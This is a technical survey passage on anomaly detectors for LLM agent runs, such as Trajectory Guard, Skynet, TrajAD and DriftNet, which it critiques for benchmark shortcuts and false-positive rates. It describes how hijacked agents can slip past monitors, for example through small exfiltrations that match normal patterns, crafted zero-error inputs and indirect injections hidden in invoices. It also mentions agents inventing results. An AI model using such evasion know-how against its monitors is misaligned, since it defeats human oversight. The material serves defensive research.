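Suppose a log records only how many invoices an agent read and how many emails it sent. In the baseline, agents usually send one email per invoice, so most runs look like (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). An autoencoder that compresses each run to a single number c can set c to the average of the two counts and rebuild the run as (c, c).

| Run | Invoices read, emails sent | Rebuilt as | Error |
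|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Ordinary, with one reminder | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.25 |
| New but valid: one summary of five invoices | (5, 1) | (3, 3) | 4 |
| Hijacked: forwards 40 invoices to a stranger | (40, 40) | (40, 40) | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the monitor flags the sensible summary but not the theft, because the error measures how far a run departs from the pattern of one email per invoice, and the theft follows that pattern exactly.

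Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that a linear autoencoder always rebuilds some points without error, however far one goes from the training data. They gave a similar diagonal-line example for a simple nonlinear network, and found the same failure in experiments with nonlinear autoencoders on synthetic data and images. An attacker could search for such points.

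Measuring the distance to the nearest baseline run would catch the theft of 40 invoices, because no past run is close to (40, 40). But if the hijacked agent forwards only two invoices, its run is (2, 2), and both scores are zero. Recording the recipients might not help an autoencoder much. If addresses vary widely between ordinary runs, the network will reconstruct all of them poorly, and one more unfamiliar address will add little to the error.

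Harmful plans are easy to build from familiar steps. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 short chains of general actions, such as searching the web and managing files, that could serve a harmful purpose. They used the same chains to generate both harmful and benign requests for training safer agents. A monitor that reads only the sequence of actions can't tell a harmful request from a benign one when both use the same chain.

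### Trajectory Guard's three attempts

Laksh Advani, an independent researcher, tried two simpler designs before developing *Trajectory Guard*. All three assess a plan, or list of steps, but only the second and third compare the plan with the task it should fulfil.

The first design computed an embedding for each step, averaged the embeddings and gave the average to standard outlier detectors. The best of these, a variational autoencoder, reached an F1 of 0.69. A one-class support vector machine reached 0.55 and an isolation forest 0.53. The test set had 1,000 good plans and 836 bad ones, so a detector that flagged every plan would have scored 0.63. Averaging dilutes a bad step and discards order, so "back up the files, then delete them" has the same average as the reverse.

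Advani next trained a text-embedding network on pairs of tasks and plans, so that each plan's embedding was close to that of its task. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the network still did not account for the order of steps. It also transferred poorly between plans written in different formats.

The final design has two branches. One turns the task's embedding into a vector of 128 numbers, v_q. The other uses a gated recurrent unit, a network that reads steps in order and updates a running summary, to turn the plan into a second 128-number vector, v_s. A decoder then tries to rebuild the steps from v_s. Training minimises a combined loss:

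L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

L_match = max(0, d(v_q, v_s) − d(v_q, v_other) + 1)

Here d is distance and v_other is the vector of a plan for a different task in the same training batch. If a task is 0.4 away from its own plan and 1.1 away from the other plan, L_match is 0.3. It drops to zero only when the other plan is at least 1.4 away. L_match penalises plans that don't suit the task. L_rebuild, the mean squared error of the rebuilt steps, penalises incoherent sequences.

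All 5,752 plans used in training were good. The matching term still needs negative examples, which are made by pairing good plans with the wrong tasks. In the terms of Steinwart and colleagues, these mismatched pairs act as a background measure. The network learns from them to recognise a plan for an entirely different task, which is easier than recognising a mostly correct plan with one harmful step added.

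On a balanced validation set, F1 was 0.92 with both terms, 0.82 with matching alone and 0.75 with rebuilding alone. The next table compares the finished detector with language models prompted to judge the same plans. Galileo and AgentAlign are the two sources of good plans, RAS-Eval is a security benchmark, and Who&When is a collection of failures by multi-agent systems.

| Detector | F1, Galileo and AgentAlign | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When | Time per plan |
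|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard did better on AgentAlign (F1 0.94) than on Galileo (0.88). The reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of the good AgentAlign plans and nearly 10% of the good Galileo ones. Across both sources it missed 9% of the bad plans, while Gemini missed 2% with a similar false-positive rate. Trajectory Guard's main advantage is therefore speed. It was 17 times as fast as the quickest judge and took only 161 ms on an ordinary processor. The times for the three larger judges include calls to outside services, but Phi-3-mini ran on a faster graphics card than Trajectory Guard and still took 27 times as long.

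Performance fell as plans got longer, from an F1 of 0.96 for plans of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed size of v_s, which has 128 numbers however long the plan is. Each step's embedding has 384 numbers, so the network compresses 1,152 numbers into v_s for a three-step plan and 4,608 for a twelve-step plan. Long valid plans then come out distorted and cause false alarms. Advani suggests adding attention, which would let the decoder use individual steps, but did not test this remedy.

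### Where the good and bad plans came from

GPT-5 wrote all 836 bad plans in the main test by inserting one to three steps into good plans. The added steps were meant to look plausible but be wrong for the task. In one published pair, GPT-5 added a search for new applications and a check for tower maintenance to a telecoms plan for checking roaming charges and upgrading a phone. These additions are irrelevant but harmless, and they resemble neither data theft nor a subtle mistake in an argument. They also make the plan longer, and Advani did not test whether counting steps would separate good plans from bad ones.

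Advani set the threshold at the value that maximised F1 on a validation set whose bad plans also came from GPT-5. The network was trained without failures, but setting the detector's threshold required them. A company using the detector would have to create its own failures or set the threshold from good runs, and the reported F1 doesn't measure how well the second option would work. Advani acknowledges that relying on synthetic anomalies risks circularity.

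The good plans were synthetic too. In AgentAlign, Mistral-Large generated the benign runs with simulated tools. Galileo's data come from a benchmark with 100 invented customer-service scenarios in each of five industries (Bhavsar, 2025, *Launching Agent Leaderboard v2*). Each has a customer's opening message and a list of five to eight goals, such as reporting a lost card. The Galileo example printed in *Trajectory Guard* looks more like a list of these goals than a record of tool calls. If the other Galileo plans are similar, matching them to their tasks is unusually easy, because every valid item already appears in the customer's message.

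The two external sets were meant to provide a more independent check, and their failures did not come from GPT-5's edits. But all 3,802 items from RAS-Eval and all 184 from Who&When were anomalous. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) also noted this in an audit of eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have a recall of 1.00 on both sets. For example, DeepSeek flagged every log in Who&When, but its precision on the synthetic test implies that it also flagged about 23% of the good plans in that test.

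Trajectory Guard's recall of 0.86 on RAS-Eval could mean that it detected the attacks, or that it flagged most RAS-Eval runs as abnormal because their tools and wording differed from its training data. Testing it on normal runs from the same benchmark would settle the question. This is feasible because a version of RAS-Eval described in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) has 200 normal tasks alongside 800 attack tasks.

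### Graphs of agents and steps

When several agents work at once, a list of steps doesn't show which agent delegated a task or whose output another agent used. A graph can record these links.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an early example, represents agents and tools as nodes in a graph, and messages and tool calls as edges. It defines normal behaviour from the system's configuration. A language model reads each agent's role and permitted tools and drafts lists of expected and suspicious behaviour, which security experts then correct. During a run, other language models and written rules check the nodes and edges, and the monitor compares the path through the graph with known attack paths. He, Wu and colleagues initially considered treating every unpredicted path as a possible attack, but expected too many false alarms.

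SentinelAgent detected the attacks staged in tests on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. These included email attacks that followed the same route as legitimate replies and differed only in content. The tests were demonstrations and did not measure recall or false-positive rate.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written expectations with a network trained on graphs of benign runs. Each node is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Edges record time order, delegation, messages and data flow. One encoder summarises the node labels and another summarises the graph's shape, such as how many later steps depend on a given one.

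Training compares each benign graph with altered copies of itself. Some copies remain valid, such as one that swaps two independent steps. Others break one of four rules: agents keep to their roles, data come from expected sources, delegated work returns to the agent that requested it, and retries stay limited. If h is the vector for the original graph and h⁺ the vector for a valid copy, each encoder minimises

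−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/T) / Σ exp(sim(h, h′)/T) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and T is a constant. The sum runs over the valid copy, the rule-breaking copies and valid copies of other graphs. The loss is small when h is much closer to h⁺ than to the rest. Although no real attack enters training, the developers chose the four rules because known attacks and failures break them. Skynet's idea of abnormality therefore owes something to their knowledge of past failures, as well as to the benign runs.

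After training, Skynet groups the benign runs into 150 clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₅₀. If z is the joint vector from both encoders, the anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

s = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖²

Several centres are useful because ordinary runs can differ greatly. Suppose they lie near 0 and near 10 on a line. A single centre at 5 gives them all a score of about 25, so the threshold must be at least that high to avoid flagging them, and a strange run at 5 scores zero. With centres at 0 and 10, the strange run scores 25 and the ordinary ones score close to zero.

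### Ordinary runs from one source, failures from others

Zhang and colleagues took their benign runs from ETO, a collection of agent runs in a household text game, a science game and a simulated shop. They used 4,494 for training, 562 for validation and 562 for testing. They took the anomalies from three other benchmarks and did not train on them, so every type of anomaly was new to the detector. They set the threshold from the scores of the benign training runs, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%.

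| Source of anomalies | Runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, mostly attacks | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench, ordinary failures | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench, mixed risks | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

The false-positive rate was 0.89% (5 of the 562 benign test runs), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.1%. Scoring a finished run took 81 ms on average, fast enough to check agents while they work.

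Recall on ATBench varied with the type of risk. Skynet caught all 25 runs with malicious tool execution and 95% of direct prompt injections, but only 74% of indirect prompt injections and 76% of failures that began within the agent. The hidden line in the invoice is an indirect injection. Zhang and colleagues explain that these two groups most closely resemble benign runs, and suggest adding checks on content.

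They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Replacing the 150 centres with one reduced recall from 94.8% to 65.6%, which is strong evidence that one centre is not enough to represent normal behaviour in this baseline. Removing the rule-breaking copies lowered recall by 4.1 points and raised false alarms from four to six. This is weaker evidence that the copies help, because the complete system's recall was 89.4% in the main experiment and 94.8% in this one, so a four-point difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

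A larger concern is that the good and bad runs came from different sources, as Abbasi and colleagues recorded in their audit. An agent in a household game uses different tools and takes different actions from one that posts messages or manages accounts, so a detector could separate the runs by source alone. Cho and colleagues had already found that a simple automaton could perfectly separate one collection of runs from another. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit such shortcuts for the competing graph detectors by removing raw text and equalising graph size, but tool names and action types remained. One competitor, Guardian, caught every anomaly from Agent-SafetyBench and AgentErrorBench with one false alarm, but only 18% of those from ATBench. A detector may therefore score almost perfectly on the first two sets with little ability to recognise what went wrong.

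ATBench would allow a more demanding test of Skynet, whose evaluation used only the benchmark's 497 unsafe runs. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, also built 503 safe runs, and created safe and unsafe variants from the same scenario outlines. In a safe variant, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. On the full set, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 68.5%, which implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe runs. Nobody has reported Skynet's false-positive rate on the safe runs. A rate near 1% would be remarkable. A high rate would suggest that Skynet had mostly learned to recognise runs unlike ETO's.

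### Finding the bad step inside a failed run

Comparing steps within the same run removes the difference in source. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with OAT, a detector that takes a run already known to have failed and tries to identify the steps responsible.

OAT represents each step t by a vector hₜ taken from the internal activity of a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. It treats these vectors as points on a continuous path and trains a small network on successful runs to reproduce the path. The network keeps taking in the observed steps as it reconstructs the path, because different sequences of actions can succeed. Each step's score is its reconstruction error, ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖².

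OAT was trained on about 80 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. On 88 failed runs from the same benchmark, its AUROC for picking out the faulty steps was 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5 prompted to find them and 0.59 for an isolation forest that scored each step separately. OAT beat a much larger model, but modelling the whole path worked only slightly better than scoring steps separately. The modest scores suggest that the task is harder when good and bad examples share the same agent, tools and format.

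OAT's threshold is unsuitable for a general alarm. Yeh and colleagues set it so that about 20% of steps in successful runs would exceed it. If false alarms were independent across steps, a successful run of ten steps would have an 89% chance of at least one. This false alarm rate is tolerable for a developer who already knows that a run failed and wants to find where to look first.

Unfamiliar input was also a problem. Before applying the trained network to Who&When, which has different agents and tasks, Yeh and colleagues used unlabelled Who&When runs to adjust the scale of the vectors. They also added a gate, a small network that can reduce the influence of observed steps when the path changes in unfamiliar ways. With both changes, AUROC was 0.76, against 0.58 for GPT-5. The gate accounted for 0.17 of that score, so without it OAT would have scored about the same as GPT-5. On MCP-Atlas,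 where the runs resembled the training data, the gate slightly reduced performance.

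## Detectors trained on labelled or manufactured failures

A normality model learns only from ordinary runs, so it can't tell a harmful departure from a harmless one. A supervised detector learns that difference from runs labelled good or bad. It still depends on a baseline, because it learns only how the bad runs in its training set differ from the good ones, which are its reference distribution.

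Let Q be the distribution of the good training runs and B the distribution of the bad ones, with equal numbers of each. A perfect classifier then gives

P(bad | τ) = B(τ) / (B(τ) + Q(τ))

This is Steinwart and colleagues' formula with B as the background measure. Changing Q changes the result even if B stays the same. Suppose good and bad invoice runs are equally common, and 30% of the bad ones open the same file twice. If the good runs come from experts, who repeat a step like this in only 1% of runs, a run that opens the same file twice is bad with probability 0.30/0.31, or 97%. If the good runs come from the company's own agents, which reopen a file to check a figure in 20% of runs, the probability is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. This second probability drops to 7% if only 5% of the company's runs are bad.

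### Breaking good runs on purpose

Labelled failures are scarce, so developers often manufacture them by damaging good runs. *TrajAD* is the most thorough example of this method. Its dataset, TrajBench, has three types of anomaly, illustrated here with the invoice agent.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Flawed reasoning, or a wrong tool or argument | The agent opens the April invoice |
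| Process inefficiency | The task succeeds, but with useless steps | The agent finds the invoice, reads it and searches for it again |
| Unwarranted continuation | The agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished | The order database is missing, so the agent invents an order total |

The researchers call their procedure "perturb-and-complete". They take a good run, choose a step t, usually from the middle, and damage it. For a task failure, they replace the agent's reasoning or change its action. For an inefficiency, they insert a loop or detour. For an unwarranted continuation, they remove a necessary tool, add conflicting constraints or insert a message that the task is complete. A language model then writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the damage. Because they know where they put the fault, labelling the run "anomaly at step t" takes no extra work.

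The good runs come from AgentBank, a public collection of expert demonstrations in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, where an agent acts in a simulated physical setting. A validator model kept 34,436 of 37,625 demonstrations, rejecting those with incoherent reasoning. The procedure produced a valid anomaly from 31,742 of those kept. Pairing each anomaly with its original gave 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. People reviewed 500 samples and agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% and its labelled location in 94.5%.

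This review is good evidence that the labels locate the damage correctly. It doesn't test whether agents fail in these ways, or whether ordinary successful runs resemble the demonstrations. TrajAD's reference distribution consists of expert runs that also passed a model's filter, whereas a working agent may hit an error, try something else and still succeed. The formal definition of inefficiency is stricter still, since any run is inefficient if a shorter one would achieve the same outcome. The validator checked the demonstrations for sound reasoning, not for length, so some of the "normal" runs may be anomalous under this definition.

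### Results on familiar and unfamiliar domains

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run, judge whether it is normal or anomalous, and identify any faulty step. They adjusted 1.8% of its parameters. The table compares the tuned model with untuned models on runs held out from training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs. For localisation, a model must give the right step number and a description of the fault that at least loosely matches the recorded one.

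| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.78% | 28.46% | 30.65% | 3.28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.64% | 64.66% | 64.20% | 9.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.16% | 69.60% | 67.90% | 5.81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.07% | 68.97% | 70.43% | 5.54% |
| TrajAD | 82.90% | 82.49% | 81.81% | 53.75% |

Training helped much more with locating a fault than with detecting one. The researchers required a description of the fault because, in early trials, models scored about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong. The untuned models are all small, so the table can't show how TrajAD compares with a leading model. If the precision and recall are for anomalous runs, they imply that TrajAD flagged about 17% of normal runs.

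Macro-F1 rose to 85.31% as the manufactured training data grew to 50,000 examples, then fell to 81.81% with the full set. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full set reached only 78.97%. The researchers blame negative transfer, in which learning from some examples harms performance on others. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the fall.

To test an unfamiliar domain, the researchers trained a second version without any embodied AI runs and then tested it on them.

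| Model tested on embodied AI | Macro-F1 | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70.89% | 11.48% |
| Trained on the other four domains | 83.09% | 38.25% |
| Trained on all five domains | 83.84% | 52.54% |

Detection carried over almost completely, but localisation lost about a third of the gain from full training. This is encouraging evidence that the detector had learned more than the tools and vocabulary of particular domains. However, the held-out tasks still used anomalies made with the same three recipes and good runs from the same collection of demonstrations.

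A detector could exploit this by recognising a change of writer. In an anomalous run, a language model wrote everything after the damage, while a normal run comes entirely from AgentBank. If the two differ in style, that difference would identify the anomalies in every domain. The weaker localisation counts somewhat against this explanation, since a change of style would also reveal the step where the damage occurred. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would be to have the same model rewrite the endings of undamaged runs and see whether TrajAD flags them.

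The paper also doesn't mention whether the researchers kept the original and damaged versions of each run together when they set aside 10% of each task's samples for testing. If they split the samples independently, about nine in ten test runs had their other version in the training set. The model could then have compared a damaged run with the original from its training data, which it couldn't do with a new run in deployment.

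### Recognising the task instead of the attack

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much better a detector can perform when its test includes tasks from its training. Zavrak represented each agent session as a graph with one node per tool call. Edges join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from the response to one reappears in the arguments of the other. Some detectors used only metadata: the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash (a number computed from the arguments). Others used embeddings of the arguments and responses.

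The main data were 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, covering 80 tasks. Zavrak divided the sessions into training, validation and test sets in two ways. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets, while a task-disjoint split tests only on tasks absent from training. The table gives AUROC for the same type of graph network under both splits.

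| Input | Random split | Unseen tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

A detector can score well by memorising which tasks are attacked most often. Suppose a dataset has 8 benign and 2 attacked runs of an alarm-setting task, and 8 benign and 90 attacked runs of a paper-finding task. A detector that recognises the task from its tools can give every paper-finding run a high score and every alarm run a low one. Its AUROC is 0.74, although it can't tell an attacked run from a benign run of the same task. On a new task, it can't use what it memorised, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

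A network can also use the hash as a shortcut. Identical arguments always have the same hash, but similar arguments usually have unrelated hashes. The network can learn the hash of the correct file path in a familiar task, then detect when an attack changes the path. In a new task, even the correct path has an unfamiliar hash.

The metadata score on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three repeats, so the size of the fall is uncertain, though it is much clearer that the score fell. The score from text features also fell, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing.

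The graph contributed little. On unseen tasks, the three graph networks scored between 0.891 and 0.917, and a network without the graph scored 0.896. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 using only pooled text embeddings. Zavrak also tried pre-training a network on benign sessions to reduce the need for labels. With a tenth of the labels, the pre-trained network scored 0.686, compared with 0.800 for one trained from scratch. With all the labels, the two scored nearly the same.

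Subtle attacks remained difficult to detect. One graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 that changed arguments alone, such as by replacing one email recipient with another.

Even the text results may partly reflect a shortcut. All the attacked sessions came from one agent model, GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions came from eight, so a detector could learn to recognise GLM-4-Flash's writing. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify this model, but the text might. Comparing attacked and benign sessions from GLM-4-Flash alone would remove the shortcut, but the dataset has too few benign sessions from that model.

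Results on ATBench, whose builders made safe and unsafe variants from the same outlines, suggest that such differences matter. The best AUROC there was 0.784, and that classifier flagged 21% of the safe runs. Zavrak attributes the lower score to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. When Zavrak pooled both datasets and added benign sessions from a third source, XGBoost reached 0.986, but Zavrak cautions that it may have recognised the source. (The study's survey of earlier detectors also lists *Trajectory Guard* as rule-based, although it is a trained recurrent autoencoder.)

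### Separating tasks may not be enough

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) detects prompt injection in a finished run and labels each step as benign, the point of injection, hijacked or a resisted injection. Its training data came from *AgentDrift* (2026), a set of synthetic runs all generated by one language model. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested the detector only on task templates it had not seen in training, and still found a shortcut in their data.

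DriftNet converts each step into an embedding of its tool, reasoning, arguments and observation. It adds four numbers that describe any email addresses in the arguments and whether those addresses or any links lie outside the user's known contacts and sites. A small transformer, a network that can relate every step to every other, then produces the step labels and a verdict on the run. In the hijacked invoice run, it should mark the step that reads the invoice as the point of injection and the step that forwards the file as hijacked. An operator would then know which document to distrust and which action to try to undo.

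On the test set, DriftNet reached an F1 of 0.983 and found the exact point of injection in 98.7% of attacked runs. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection, but it did flag 6 of the 204 hard negatives, which are legitimate runs that look like attacks.

However, each synthetic run takes place in an invented setting with a user, a company and contacts, and the same settings appear in both the training and test sets. A lookup table that stored only the most common label for each setting would classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common label overall. DriftNet's four added numbers don't reveal the setting, but its embeddings include the names. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that the setting is the same throughout a run, so memorising it can't explain the accurate step labels. Memorisation could still have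 inflated the score for whole runs.

They also read all 12 attacks that DriftNet missed. In nine, the step labelled as the point of injection contained no readable instruction. A generator doesn't always write what it was supposed to. A detector trained on the output of a single generator may also learn that generator's style. Abbasi and colleagues found that their reimplementation of DriftNet did not generalize to recorded runs from another benchmark.

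### Recorded runs labelled by a model

A team that includes several of TrajAD's researchers later studied faults that agents produce on their own. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw, an agent framework, with six language models. The tasks came from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark that checks whether the agent succeeded. They found unreliable conduct along the way in 9.33% of the 31,135 runs that passed this check.

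Their labels came mainly from a language model. In the first version, the model decided whether a run needed closer analysis, chose one of several types of anomaly, located it and checked the answers for consistency. It also received a risk score computed from signs such as errors and changes to data. Liu and colleagues report that 92.70% of successful runs with high scores were anomalous, but this figure is partly a result of the model using the score when it labelled the runs. For the training and test sets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled the runs again with a single prompt, and Liu and colleagues kept only those with high-confidence labels, which left 23,857 runs for training and 2,646 for testing.

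Two people independently labelled 300 of the test runs without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with their final verdict on 280, or 93.3%, but calling every run normal would have given 91.7% agreement, because 275 of the runs were normal. The model found all 25 runs that the people judged anomalous, but it also marked 20 normal runs as anomalous, so only 25 of its 45 anomaly labels, about 56%, matched their verdict. The two people disagreed on 22 runs before settling their differences, so the boundary between normal and anomalous was unclear to them too.

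Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on the machine-made labels. It flagged 18.2% of the test runs, close to the labelled anomaly rate of 14.8%, while GPT-5.4 with a short prompt flagged 41.6%. Both caught 81.3% of the labelled anomalies, so the trained model did better only by raising fewer false alarms. A detector can still flag the wrong runs when its flag rate is close to the anomaly rate. Of Gemma's 482 flags, 164 did not match an anomaly label.

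The next table adds the comparison with human labels. The "guide", which some models received in the prompt, explains the anomaly types and their boundaries.

| Detector | F1, model's labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, short prompt | 0.426 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.4, guide | n/a | 0.557 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.729 | 0.583 |
| MiniMax-M3, guide | n/a | 0.704 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untuned, guide | n/a | 0.750 |

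The two columns aren't directly comparable, partly because people found anomalies in only 8.3% of their sample, and a lower base rate reduces precision. But in the human column, the guide nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score and removed most of the fine-tuned model's advantage. Much of what Gemma 3 learned from thousands of labels may have been Liu and colleagues' definition of an anomaly, which a few pages of instructions can also convey. The ranking at the top is uncertain because there were only 25 anomalous runs. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.441 to 0.712 for the fine-tuned Gemma 3 and 0.604 to 0.862 for Gemma 4 with the guide.

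Some types of failure also have far more recorded examples than others. The table shows how often the fine-tuned detector flagged each type of anomaly and how often it identified the type correctly.

| Type of anomaly | Test runs | Flagged | Right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on despite signs that it can't do the task | 202 | 93% | 89% |
| Acting before resolving an ambiguity | 134 | 72% | 63% |
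| Relying on weak evidence | 33 | 52% | 15% |
| Changing something external too early | 12 | 67% | 0% |
| Ignoring an error and taking riskier steps | 10 | 80% | 0% |

The detector never correctly named the two rarest types of anomaly, but it flagged 16 of the 22 runs containing them as some other anomaly. That is useful for an alarm, though the numbers are small. A developer could manufacture more examples of the rare types, but doing so would introduce the shortcuts described above.

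Liu and colleagues also withheld one agent model, GPT-OSS-20B, from training. F1 on its runs was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when training included them, so performance fell only slightly on a new agent model. They did not test the detector on new tasks. The six models attempted BFCL tasks from the same collection, and the split balanced tasks between the training and test sets instead of separating them. Zavrak's objection therefore applies here too, because if a vague request leads several models to guess, a detector could learn to flag the request itself.

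### How natural failures differ

Natural failures often lack the definite bad step that people usually insert to manufacture a failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failed runs on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and the final state of a database determines success. They replayed each run to find the decisive step, the first database change that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had one. In the rest, the agent gave up or stopped while success was still possible.

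None of TrajAD's recipes specifically makes an agent stop too soon, and its third type trains the detector to catch the opposite fault, carrying on too long. A detector with excellent results on TrajBench might therefore miss the most common failure on τ-bench. TrajAD has not been tested on τ-bench, so its performance there is unknown.

The share of failures with a decisive step also varies widely. For the same agent model, it was 36.4% on airline tasks but only 2.3% on retail tasks. On the telecom tasks in a later version of the benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, it was 87.4%. Inserted errors may therefore represent natural failures fairly well in one setting and very badly in another.

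Simple shortcuts work on natural failures too. When an agent gives up, labellers conventionally mark the step where it gives up as the faulty one, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs dominated by such failures. On failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. Treating longer transcripts as more likely failures gave an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, on retail tasks. A detector that learned from inserted detours to treat long runs as failures would therefore do badly on the retail tasks.

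Naagarajan and Streif also showed how much a text-based detector can depend on who wrote the text. Their detector compared the agent's messages with those from successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when another model did, with the agent's settings unchanged. A second detector, which read the agent's internal activity, scored 0.781 and 0.810 respectively. These results give reason for concern about TrajAD, whose damaged runs may include a change of writer, and DriftNet, whose data came from a single generator.

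Labels added very little in this setting. A detector that combined three signals and learned only from successful runs reached an AUROC of 0.859, and using labelled failures to adjust the weights raised it to 0.862. A classifier trained on labelled internal activity did worse than a simple measure of distance from successful runs. Labels clearly helped on TrajBench and OpenClawBench, where the task was to learn the developers' categories. They may help less when the failures are varied and the detector already has a suitable measure of normal behaviour.

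### What each kind of failure can establish

Some datasets combine the two methods. In RAS-Eval's attacked sessions, researchers staged the attack but a real agent responded to it. In AgentDrift, a language model wrote both the attack and the response. The table separates these cases.

| Source of the failure | What the developer controls | What a good result supports | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
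| Damaged or invented run | The fault, its location and often the agent's response | The detector can recognise this kind of fault | It may recognise the generator or the recipe |
| Staged attack on a real agent | The attack | The detector can recognise how this agent behaves under this attack | The benign runs may come from other agents or tasks |
| Recorded failure | The tasks and the method of labelling | The detector can find faults that occur in this agent's work | Labels may be wrong, and rare faults have few examples |

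Manufactured failures are best for controlled comparisons. A developer can change one argument, keep everything before it the same and test whether the detector flags the change. Manufactured failures also let developers study disasters without waiting for them to happen. But the developer decides how often each fault occurs, so an average score over a manufactured set can't predict how many failures the detector will miss in real use. TrajBench gives each of its three failure types equal weight, while in OpenClawBench's test set the most common type has 20 times as many runs as the rarest.

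Recorded failures can provide such an estimate, but only for similar agents and tasks, and only if the labels are sound. They work best when an objective check exists, such as τ-bench's database. Even then, the check may measure something other than abnormality, since thousands of OpenClaw runs passed BFCL's test but were still labelled anomalous. Recorded data also reveal little about attacks nobody has yet tried against the agent.

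A developer could train a detector on manufactured failures and test it on recorded failures and successes from one agent doing the same tasks. Recognising the generator's style would not help on this test, so the detector would have to use the agent's behaviour to tell failures from successes. TrajAD and DriftNet were both tested on data made in the same way as their training data, so it is unclear from their published scores whether they rely on the generator's style.

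## Tests with rare attacks, new tools and new benchmarks

Attacks are usually much rarer in deployment than in a detector's test set, and the monitored agents eventually get new tools and new kinds of work. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues published tests of one set of detectors under each of these conditions. Their results on rare attacks follow from a short calculation.

### From recall to precision

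Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Among N runs, πN are bad and the detector flags R·πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are good and it flags F·(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the bad share of everything flagged, and N cancels:

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If 2% of runs are attacked, a detector with a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192 has a precision of about 0.076. Among 1,000 runs, it flags about 15 of the 20 attacked runs and 188 of the 980 good ones, so an analyst reads about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision would be higher if attacks made up a larger share of runs.

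| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.076 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 |

Written as odds, the formula separates the detector's contribution from that of the traffic:

P / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

Here recall is about 4 times the false-positive rate, so an alert raises the odds of an attack from 1:49 to about 4:49. Perfect recall at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only from 0.076 to 0.096. To make half the alerts true at the present recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1.6%.

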